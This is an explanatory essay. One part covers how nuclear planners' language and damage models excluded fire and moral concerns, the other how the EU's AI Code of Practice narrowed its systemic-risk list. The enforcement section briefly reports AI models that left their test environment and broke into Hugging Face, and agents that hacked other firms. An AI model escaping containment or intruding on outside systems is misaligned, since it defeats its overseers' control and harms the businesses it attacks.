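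Much of the language was euphemism. Analysts called dead civilians "collateral damage", and they called a bomb "clean" if it released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "surgically clean" strike was an attack on the enemy's weapons and command posts. Cohn collected official American estimates of the deaths from such a strike, which ranged from 2 million to 50 million. Sexual and domestic imagery was also common. An officer on a submarine invited visitors to pat a missile, and crews called the rows of launch tubes "the Christmas tree farm". Cohn warned against inferring the men's motives from their metaphors. She liked many of the men and found them unusually decent and funny.

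Cohn's findings about who could speak, and about what, matter more for policy. She had long believed that expert language serves partly to exclude outsiders, so she asked her questions in plain English. However complicated the question, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, and it did not seem to occur to any of them that she was using plain English on purpose. She soon gave up and began to use terms like "escalation dominance" and "preemptive strikes", and the analysts gave her long, detailed answers. The same woman asked both times, so the analysts' attitude to women cannot by itself explain the difference. But this is one person's account, and Cohn may have been asking better questions by the time she switched.

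Once she had learned the language, she could not express some of her concerns in it. It had no word for peace, and the nearest term, "strategic stability", leaves out the political and social conditions that people usually mean by peace. An expert who used the word "peace" to question a weapon sounded like a soft-headed activist and lost standing. Politicians used the word freely. When Reagan renamed the MX missile "the Peacekeeper", the analysts laughed, though they called the same missile a "damage limitation weapon".

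Cohn also compared two descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear attack. One came from a novel that Hisako Matsubara based on survivors' memories, in which faceless figures scream in black dust. In the other, an American general listed the difficulties of keeping communications working in a "nuclear environment", such as damage from electromagnetic pulses and enemy jamming. The general's words are blander, but Cohn's main point is that he wrote as a user of the weapons, who needs working radios to launch the next one, while the novelist wrote from the position of the victims. Cohn argued that technostrategic language can express only the user's point of view, so planners who said "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" would still be reasoning about weapons.

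Cohn quoted a 1985 passage about a proposed arms control scheme under which every missile would carry one warhead. The writer reasoned that an attacker would use up more missiles than he destroyed, and so would end up worse off than the victim. This comparison counted only missiles. Cohn pointed out that the victim's country would just have suffered perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions, while the aggressor's would be untouched.

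This objection is fair as a criticism of the passage, which a columnist, Charles Krauthammer, rather than a strategist wrote for a magazine, but it is less fair to the theory. The standard argument about first strikes, as in the example of countries A and B, does include the cities each side stands to lose, but only as losses that might deter a leader. It gives a leader no reason to count deaths in the other country or deaths from fallout around the silos.

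The more Cohn talked in the experts' language, the less nuclear war frightened her, and she could go for days without thinking about the people it would burn. She once became excited about a new military argument for "no first use", a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and then realised with horror that she had been acting as though the moral argument were not enough. Critics of nuclear policy therefore faced a dilemma, because people with influence would listen to them only if they learned the language, but in learning it they might lose the views they had come to express.

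Cohn suspected that the language usually served as a "gloss" on decisions officials had made for other reasons, and she warned critics that mastering it might bring them less influence than they hoped. Wilson later made a similar point about the theory of stability. If Cohn was right, the missing word had little effect on which missiles the United States built. It probably had more effect on the public argument about them, because it influenced who seemed qualified to object.

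In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025), Colleen Larkin, who studies how policymakers have talked about nuclear weapons, finds that most of Cohn's article holds up nearly four decades after it appeared. Analysts still talk about "limited" nuclear war and "stability" without making clear what they mean, and Larkin admits to having felt impatient with newcomers who recoiled from the jargon. University teachers assign the article enthusiastically, but the leading American journals publish little research like it.

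Larkin also has reservations, noting that every field has its insider language, that most people in this one want to reduce nuclear dangers, and that some detachment is probably necessary to do the work at all. Larkin says Cohn describes the dilemma of entry but cannot resolve it. Moral questions do come up now, at least sometimes. Larkin once saw nuclear professionals come close to a fistfight over civilian deaths in a "limited" exchange. Larkin leaves open how exactly bland language distorts decisions and whether it makes leaders more willing to use the weapons. Cohn's fieldwork could not have settled these questions, because she spent the year mainly with analysts and students, not the officials who decide.

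### Why planners counted blast and ignored fire

The effect of calculations on policy is easier to trace than the effect of language, because American planners used calculations directly to decide how many bombs to aim at each target. The best-documented case is fire. A nuclear explosion crushes buildings with a wave of compressed air, and its heat ignites paper, wood and furnishings over a wide area at the same moment. In a city these fires join and heat an enormous volume of air, which rises and draws in cooler air from all sides at hurricane force, making the fire fiercer. Specialists call this a mass fire, or firestorm, and nobody inside it would survive. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of 15,000 tons of TNT, or 15 kilotons, and its fire burned out 4.4 square miles within hours.

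For half a century, American planners left out fire damage when they calculated what their nuclear weapons would destroy. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, described this omission in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) and summarised her account in the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society* (2005). She estimates that for weapons of about 100 kilotons or more, used on targets in cities and suburbs, fire would usually do severe damage two to five times farther out than blast. Because area grows with the square of distance, fire would severely damage an area four to 25 times as large as blast would.

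Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) presents this example alongside declassified documents on the planners' methods. The blast would wreck the Pentagon and knock down nearby buildings. The fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a circle with a radius of roughly three and a half to four and a half miles. Eden calls the estimate that fire doubles the damage very conservative.

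Air Force analysts developed "vulnerability numbers" to predict how well different targets would withstand blast, but these numbers did not account for fire. A planner who had to be sure of destroying a factory might therefore assign it a second bomb when the first would have burned it down. As Eden (2004) writes in *City on Fire*, this allowed planners to demand a far larger arsenal than they needed.

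In 1952, RAND analysts already expected a firestorm as far as four miles from a five-megaton explosion. In late 1960, when a new joint staff produced the first unified American plan for nuclear war, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, wrote that many firestorms were certain. He also complained that the plan's standard of destruction was so high that the ruined facilities of Hiroshima would not have met it. Burke also had a bureaucratic motive, since he thought the Air Force was using the plan to take control of nuclear targeting. But George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, agreed with him and told Eisenhower that the planners had counted only blast and that the result was "overkill". Eisenhower told an aide that the briefing had "frightened the devil out of me". In 1961 the planning staff answered that firestorms "may or may not occur" and carried on as before.

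Eden traces the neglect of fire to before the Second World War, when air intelligence officers wanted to destroy particular installations with high explosives and so learned to think about damage to structures. After the war, American survey teams in Hiroshima and Nagasaki recorded the fires in detail, but regarded them as a nuisance that made the blast damage harder to measure. The experts who developed the prediction system included leading civil engineers, such as Nathan Newmark of the University of Illinois, who understood how buildings respond to force but had no training in predicting fire. Before a test in Nevada in 1953, staff made a house fire-resistant so that fire would not interfere with their observations of the blast. As years of work made blast easier to predict, experts came to see fire as inherently unpredictable.

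People who had worked on weapons effects confirmed much of this in 2005, in letters that *Physics Today* published under the title *Book Review on Fire*. The physicist Harold Brode (2005), who had spent decades studying blast, agreed that the designers of the targeting method had included no fire experts comparable to the engineers. John Lewis (2005), who had planned nuclear tests for the Defense Department, recalled that his colleagues kept experiments on fire and structures separate. He described a sort of "group-think" in which people gradually forgot about the fires as results from the test sites replaced the Japanese data.

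Eden calls this an "organizational frame". Hughes (2006) describes it in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* as the perspective from which an organisation decides what counts as a problem, how to represent it and what kind of solution is acceptable. This is closer to Schön and Rein's idea of a frame than to Entman's. Nobody had to decide to omit fire, because the analysts had learned from their training and tools that it was not their subject.

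Habit may not be the whole explanation. Hughes suggests that planners found mass fire too horrible to think about, or feared that citizens who understood it would oppose the weapons. In a 1957 letter that Burr published, Captain John Morse, an assistant to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that a Pentagon study had found smaller bombs would be enough if planners counted all the effects of an explosion, and that the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed every copy. Morse mentioned fallout but not fire, so his letter does not show that anyone hid the danger of firestorms, but it does suggest that some officials did not want to hear that they could use smaller bombs. Eden argues against explaining the omission by organisational interests, and Brode and Lewis, who would have been well placed to know, say there was no conspiracy.

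The physics is also in dispute. The physicist Peter Zimmerman, who reviewed *Whole World on Fire* for *Physics Today*, pointed out that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires before the 1980s, and accused Eden of imagining a conspiracy. Eden (2005) replied that she had argued against that idea and that he had got the bomb's size and the height of its explosion wrong. Zimmerman (2005) apologised for the figures but objected to the height she had actually chosen. Specialists compare blast from bombs of different sizes by scaling the height of the explosion by the cube root of the bomb's power. A 300-kiloton bomb is 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the cube root of 20 is about 2.7, so the equivalent of Hiroshima's 1,800 feet is nearly 5,000 feet. A bomb that explodes much lower flattens a smaller area of ordinary buildings, which makes fire damage look greater relative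 to blast damage.

Brode defended the lower height because an attacker who wanted to destroy the Pentagon's underground floors might well choose it. The ratio of two to five therefore depends partly on the attacker's target. It was also uncertain whether mass fires would form at all. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported, in a study reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, that there was "no basis for estimating" how likely they were.

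With government money, Brode's team worked out a method of predicting fire damage and concluded that it could be about as reliable as predicting blast damage. The team and the war planners tested combined predictions of fire and blast damage on 50 sample targets and then on 300. The government came close to adopting the method in early 1991 but had shelved the project by the end of the year. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, thought the work was unnecessary because "fire is gravy" and could only make the damage worse. In October 2004, American war plans still did not count fire as a way of destroying targets.

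Colley's remark makes sense if the only question is whether the bomb will destroy its target. An attacker who wants to be sure of that should rely on the effects he can predict and treat anything else as a bonus. But leaving out fire makes an estimate of deaths too low. In May 2002 American officials wanted to warn the leaders of India and Pakistan what a nuclear war between them would do. The intelligence estimate they used, 12 million deaths, was made with a method designed for attackers and did not include anyone killed by mass fire.

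### What scientists gave up to be heard

Nobody had thought to include fire experts, but the government excluded some other people deliberately. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, had advised against the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and his career as an adviser ended in 1954, as von Hippel notes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The historian Paul Rubinson argues in *Redefining Science* that other scientists took the verdict against Oppenheimer as an ultimatum. They did not break with the government, although some observers had predicted they would. By the late 1950s, a new group of advisers was willing to keep moral objections to themselves in return for influence. Officials increasingly treated science as a purely technical service to national security and dismissed scientists' moral criticism as "emotional".

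According to Rubinson's dissertation, *Containing science*, officials sometimes questioned the loyalty of scientists who gave moral reasons for ending the arms race. When scientists gave technical reasons, the government promoted other scientists who made equally technical arguments for the opposite side. At other times it adopted part of the critics' case. Scientists also found it harder to campaign because they believed experts should be objective and stay out of politics.

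The debate about banning nuclear tests shows what critics lost by arguing in technical terms. According to Kai-Henrik Barth, a historian of science, the United States had consistently argued since 1946 that arms control agreements were worthless without adequate means of checking them. Physicists who wanted a ban therefore had to show that the Soviet Union could not cheat. By 1959 the two governments could not agree on how to detect small underground explosions. A scientist could spend years on that problem without getting to say that testing was wrong. By arguing on these terms, critics also accepted that a ban was worth having only if it left the United States no weaker, so a reasonable doubt about seismic instruments was enough to stop part of the ban.

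*Containing science* concludes that the government consistently defeated the scientists' dissent. That is true if their aim was disarmament. Insiders with narrower aims did better, as the 1972 treaty on missile defence shows. But the bargain also weakened scientists' connection with the public. When mass protest returned in the 1980s, activists based their case on the immorality of nuclear weapons, which most scientists had stopped talking about. According to a review of *Redefining Science*, the scientists whom officials had thought unpatriotic found a new role only then.

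### Fallout and the test ban

Public concern eventually put the health effects of nuclear tests on the agenda, with help from scientists outside the American government. In 1954 the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime bomb project on moral grounds, began to study the radioactive material that tests released. His calculations showed that the United States had greatly understated the amount, and press coverage of them added to public anger, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. In 1956 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, answered such worries by claiming that hydrogen bomb tests had humanitarian value because the new designs produced proportionally less fallout. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete test ban, and 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks.

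Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, studied how much difference such protest made. Eisenhower was willing to consider arms control, but halting nuclear tests was not among his favourite proposals. Pressure at home and abroad convinced his administration that any talks would have to give priority to ending them. Once serious negotiations began, though, protesters had little influence on the details. Knopf found much the same in the 1980s, when the nuclear freeze movement pushed Reagan into talks earlier than he had planned but never got a freeze.

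The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* (2009), it still allowed underground tests if the radioactive debris stayed within the country that carried them out. The three governments thus dealt with public complaints about fallout while keeping the freedom to develop new weapons. France and China did not sign, and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty was a success for public health, but at best a partial one for those who, like Pauling, wanted all testing to stop, because the negotiators had settled where countries could test without settling whether they should. As Zimmerman notes, it also had the side effect of ending the large open-air experiments that might have shown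 planners how mass fires start and spread.

Fallout got onto the agenda in about three years, while fire stayed out of the war plans for half a century. One likely reason is that fallout came down on voters in peacetime, whereas fire would matter only in a war. Another is that scientists such as Rotblat could calculate fallout without the government's help. The war plans were secret, so few outsiders knew how the planners estimated damage, and none could publish a rival figure.

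### The treaty that the nuclear powers have not joined

Half a century later, opponents of nuclear weapons tried a more ambitious approach. Governments and campaigners met at three conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit, Mexico, and Vienna in 2014. They asked what happens to people when a nuclear weapon explodes and whether anyone could help them, rather than how to keep deterrence stable. Knopf describes the meetings as a way of informing diplomats, which also created momentum for negotiations on a ban. The campaigners were taking the issue to a different venue, a strategy Baumgartner and Jones describe. Countries without nuclear weapons, which had no seat at the talks between the superpowers, each had a vote at the United Nations.

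In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It came into force in January 2021 and is the first treaty to forbid making, owning or using nuclear weapons under any circumstances, as Kawasaki (2026) explains in a Japanese newsletter. By December 2026, 101 countries had joined or were joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons had done either, and neither had the NATO members, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American weapons for protection.

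The conversation at the treaty's first review conference, which opened in New York on 30 November 2026, was different from the one between the superpowers. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in a video message that eliminating nuclear weapons was the only guarantee against their use, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, spoke for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which published her statement (2026). The expected agenda included survivors of the atomic bombings and of nuclear tests. The delegates agreed to help communities harmed by testing but postponed setting up the international trust fund meant to support this work, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

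The countries in the treaty still use experts. They have a scientific advisory group that studies what the use of nuclear weapons would do to people. They are also working on ways to verify that a country has dismantled its weapons, which addresses the arms controllers' old objection about verification. The campaigners have changed the questions that experts work on and some of the people who get to ask them.

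The humanitarian meetings and the treaty have not changed the arsenals. Knopf says the treaty's supporters knew that no nuclear-armed country would join, and hoped instead to strengthen the belief that the weapons are unacceptable. He thinks the meetings may have done more than the treaty itself to reduce the risk of war in the short run, because leaders have to be taught how destructive nuclear weapons are. He calls this speculation, but Eden's work makes it more plausible by showing that even the officials in charge of the war plans relied on figures that left out fire. The arms controllers can fairly reply that their approach produced binding limits on American and Russian weapons, which the humanitarian approach has not. The last treaty between the two countries with such limits expired in February 2026.

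## How a definition of systemic risk narrowed the European Union's list

The drafters of the European Union's rules for the most powerful AI models published each version, so changes to the list of dangers are easy to trace. In November 2024, the list of dangers that every company signing up to the rules would have to assess included large-scale discrimination. The drafters had removed it by March 2025 and did not restore it in the final text of July 2025.

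The rules implement the AI Act, an EU law that came into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act applies to AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter applies to general-purpose models, which companies use to build many such products. Providers of the most capable models, called models with systemic risk, have to assess and reduce the systemic risks their models create. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group once its training has used more than a certain amount of computation. The meaning of "systemic risk" then determines which risks the provider has to look for.

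### The definition

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
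- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on the model and their customers.

The definition therefore covers fundamental rights, which in EU law include privacy and freedom from discrimination. Recital 110 is more explicit and mentions discriminatory content, harmful bias and threats to privacy alongside major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, guide its interpretation but impose no duties of their own.

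The words "specific to" in the definition can be read broadly or narrowly. Suppose one of the most advanced models marks down job applications from people with foreign names, and thousands of employers use it. On a broad reading, this is a systemic risk because the model is so advanced and widely used. On a narrow reading, it is a systemic risk only if the bias comes from whatever makes the model advanced. If an older, weaker model did the same thing, the risk would not be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the provider could leave it out of the assessment however many applicants it harmed.

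Scholars had noticed that the definition was unclear. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, criticised its vague and overlapping terms, such as "high-impact" and "significant impact", and asked whether companies would exploit the ambiguity. According to Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, the Act turns the uncertainty about these models into a flexible legal category instead of resolving it. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* traces the term "systemic risk" to AI safety researchers' worries about uncontrollable systems and cascading failures, and objects that the legislators treated it as settled when specialists still dispute it. Much like "AI safety" in American policy, the term let lawmakers agree on a text while leaving others to decide what the regulator would look for.

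### Four versions of the list

The job fell to the 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that a company can sign to show how it will comply with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, appointed them. Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the technology policy specialist Marietje Schaake, wrote the part on systemic risk.

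| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
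| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Provider considers it and decides whether it is systemic |
| Privacy | Optional | Provider considers it | Optional | Provider considers it and decides whether it is systemic |
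| Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent | Open question | Provider considers it | Optional | Provider considers it and decides whether it is systemic |

The first draft had six compulsory risks. The drafters admitted they were unsure of their criteria and asked readers what should make a risk systemic and how the list should treat child sexual abuse material. Privacy was never on the compulsory list, because the drafters mentioned it only as an example of a further risk that companies might identify.

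Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight, which left five risks on the list. It also set out the considerations the drafters had used to choose them. Some came from the legal definition, including whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it would happen fast, set off further harms or be hard to reverse. The remaining considerations were practical, namely whether major international documents recognised the risk, whether a model's provider could assess it, and whether someone, possibly a provider, had already shown how to assess it in part.

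Large-scale discrimination was still on the compulsory list in December. The drafters attributed it to a model's "propensities", which they defined as characteristics "beyond capabilities", but they described manipulation as specific to capabilities such as persuasion. The difference had no consequences yet, because being specific to high-impact capabilities was one consideration among several.

In the third draft, of 11 March 2025, being specific to high-impact capabilities became a condition for fully assessing some risks. A company would always have to assess CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It would consider other reasonably foreseeable risks, but would "select" them for full assessment only if they met the condition. The drafters had already described discrimination as a risk that did not. In the summary of commitments in Oliver, Peukert, Samwald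 and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies likewise promise to select the systemic risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment". The drafters added that a gap in the code would not release a company from its duty under the Act to deal with systemic risks, but the company itself would decide whether that duty applied to a risk outside the compulsory four.

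Requiring a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models favours new dangers over familiar ones, regardless of how much harm each causes. Weak models cannot help much with a biological weapon, so that risk is easy to connect with the most advanced models. Language models of all sizes pick up prejudice from their training text, so prejudice looks like a property of language models in general.

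The words "specific to" in the text give the narrow reading some support, but it is hard to apply consistently. Weaker models can also give a would-be attacker some help, so the drafters counted a model as a CBRN risk if it "significantly" lowers the barriers. If a large increase in danger is enough to make a weapons risk specific to advanced models, a large increase in biased decisions should be enough too.

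### Whether other laws cover the rest

The drafters said they took the excluded risks seriously but thought other rules dealt with them better. They named the parts of the AI Act on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. A week later the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that each of the four leaves a gap.

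The AI Act's rules on systems apply to a model only once it is part of a system in one of the Act's regulated categories. Even for high-risk systems, the protection is limited. Only public authorities and some private bodies must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. The provider has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design, which may exclude bias already present in the model. Providers must check their data for bias, but the CDT says this duty applies to the maker of the underlying model only if it also provides the system. The draft code did not require model makers to tell their customers what they had done to detect bias.

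The GDPR applies to some models, but in 2024 Europe's data protection authorities decided to judge case by case whether a model contains personal data. They also listed safeguards that companies could use, without requiring any of them. The CDT thought the code could have made those safeguards standard practice.

The Digital Services Act requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights only if they run online platforms or search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company that makes a model but runs no such service has no such duty. The CDT also cites an analysis of the first reports under that law, which found that platforms had focused on their users' behavior and neglected the design of their own services. The Digital Markets Act covers a few dominant companies that regulators call gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess fundamental rights.

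The CDT also disputed that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is the kind of link to advanced capabilities that the drafters required. The research covers only one dialect and does not show that all kinds of bias grow with scale, but it makes it hard to rule out discrimination for every model in advance.

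The CDT makes a strong case that the other laws leave gaps, but its case that the code would have filled them is less complete, because much discrimination depends on choices a model's maker never sees, such as the instructions an employer writes and its cut-off score for rejecting applicants. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had an answer to this in her response to the third draft. She compared general-purpose models to engines, and pointed out that regulators set safety standards for engines instead of separately certifying each vehicle built around one. A tendency to associate certain names with poor work is like a fault in the engine, since every recruitment product built on the model will have it, and the maker is best placed to find it. The employer's cut-off score is more like how someone drives. A sensible rule would give both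 the maker and the employer a duty, but the drafters relied on other laws, which left most of the responsibility with the employer and the firms in between.

### The letters to the Commission

On 25 March 2025 the press reported that eight of the AI Act's negotiators had written to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups, including Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act. The eighth was Carme Artigas, who had represented the EU's governments in the talks during Spain's presidency of the Council.

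The eight lawmakers protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", and said that this "was never the intention". In their view, the drafters had confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of what the providers of those models have to assess. High-impact capabilities are a test for the first question, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. On the second, the lawmakers thought providers had to assess any large-scale risk to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, whether or not it came from the model's advanced abilities. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform that is big enough has to examine all its systemic risks. They also cited case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which reserves a law's essential rules for the legislature, and asked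 Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

The letter is good evidence of what leading negotiators believed they had agreed, but it does not address the awkward words "specific to". Those words appear in the definition of the risk as well as in the rules on which models to cover, so the drafters had not simply mixed up two provisions. But the drafters' reading gives the mention of fundamental rights in Article 3(65) little effect and makes much of Recital 110 pointless. Each side has to treat part of the text as almost meaningless. The EU's courts could settle the dispute, but the eight signatories could not do so by recalling their intentions, especially as only one of them had spoken for the governments.

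Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the CDT's European office, then wrote to Virkkunen as well. *Civil society’s urgent warning* gave more attention than the lawmakers had to child sexual abuse material and to intimate images made without consent. It also warned that if a risk moved to the optional list, outside assessors would examine it only if a company had identified it, and a company that had not selected it would not have to tell its business customers about it. If a standards body later based a technical standard on the code, the letter added, fundamental rights would appear in it only as background information.

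The letter also reported a reason the drafters had given on their website, which was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using the kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". In these frameworks, AI companies describe how they will test for severe dangers and what they will do if they find any. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited dealt meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content, and that Meta's and Google's omitted bias and discrimination.

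### Appendix 1 of the final code

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, changed the structure again. It has no list of optional risks, and companies now "identify" systemic risks by two routes rather than "select" them.

By the first route, every signatory has to treat the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4 as systemic:

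- CBRN: the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious person to obtain or use a weapon.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- Cyber offence: the model could enable large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

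The second route, under Measure 2.1, requires the company to compile its own list of risks that could be systemic. It has to start from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also draw on a long list of examples, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The company then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

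Appendix 1.2 names three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, and the first repeats the earlier condition that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Six further characteristics count towards treating a risk as systemic but are not required. They include whether the risk increases with a model's capabilities or reach, materialises quickly, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to do disproportionate harm. Most of the six describe a sudden attack better than a million small unfair decisions by thousands of employers, although discrimination would fit the one about reach.

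A signatory must draw on discrimination as an example when it compiles its list of risks, so it cannot ignore a model that marks down applicants with foreign names. If its engineers find that older models show the same bias, they can conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and stop there. If they find that the bias gets worse as models improve, as in the dialect research, they have a reason to continue. The company does not make this decision for biological weapons because the drafters have already made it.

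The critics gained something between March and July. Companies have to consider fundamental rights, which the drafters also mentioned in several other places. The drafters listed discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, and their definition of harmful manipulation refers to exploitation based on protected characteristics such as race. But four risks still always count as systemic, while others, including discrimination, count only if the company says they do.

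A risk that drops out at the identification stage receives none of the later scrutiny. Once a company has identified a risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might come about, tests the model, estimates the risk and keeps monitoring after release. The drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most kinds of test. The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and must reduce any risk above that level before it proceeds. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators, and it must send the AI Office a report before it puts the model on the market.

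### Signatures and enforcement

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show in its own way that it does.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models began with 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI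 Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier the code's drafters had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

The first test came almost at once, in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU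 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

By October 2026, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked other firms (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

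The incidents count in the drafters' favour. Loss of control was the most speculative item on their list in 2024, and within two years models had escaped from a test and broken into another company. The incidents also fit the compulsory list well, since they combine loss of control with cyber offence. But we learn little from investigating a break-in about the risks that the drafters left to the companies. A hacked firm usually finds out and complains, whereas an applicant whom a model has marked down probably never learns of it, so the AI Office is unlikely to hear about such cases unless somebody has a duty to look for them.

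Events since July 2025 have also tested the claim that other laws would deal with the excluded risks. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the changes include a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The drafters could cite it as proof that such harms belong in another part of the law, and the CDT could reply that legislators had to write it because existing laws were not enough.

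The record on discrimination is worse. The same amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but 高 notes that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point. The drafters could not have known about the delay, but it means that the main law they relied on to address discrimination by AI systems will not apply until more than two years after they finished the code.

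### Expert judgement or lobbying

The civil society groups wrote that they feared the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". The companies did have good access. The AI Office held a workshop for model providers on 23 October 2024, before the first draft appeared (Lacourt, *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024), and the chairs and vice-chairs led more of these workshops in later rounds. When the third draft came out, the European Commission promised more workshops for providers and for member states, and said that the chairs also planned to invite civil society and smaller companies that build on the models (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

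Other people also had a say. About 1,000 took part in the process, and the drafters received 427 submissions before they began writing, 354 on the first draft, and 336 on the second. But written comments from hundreds of people have less influence than a meeting with the few companies whose signatures the code needs.

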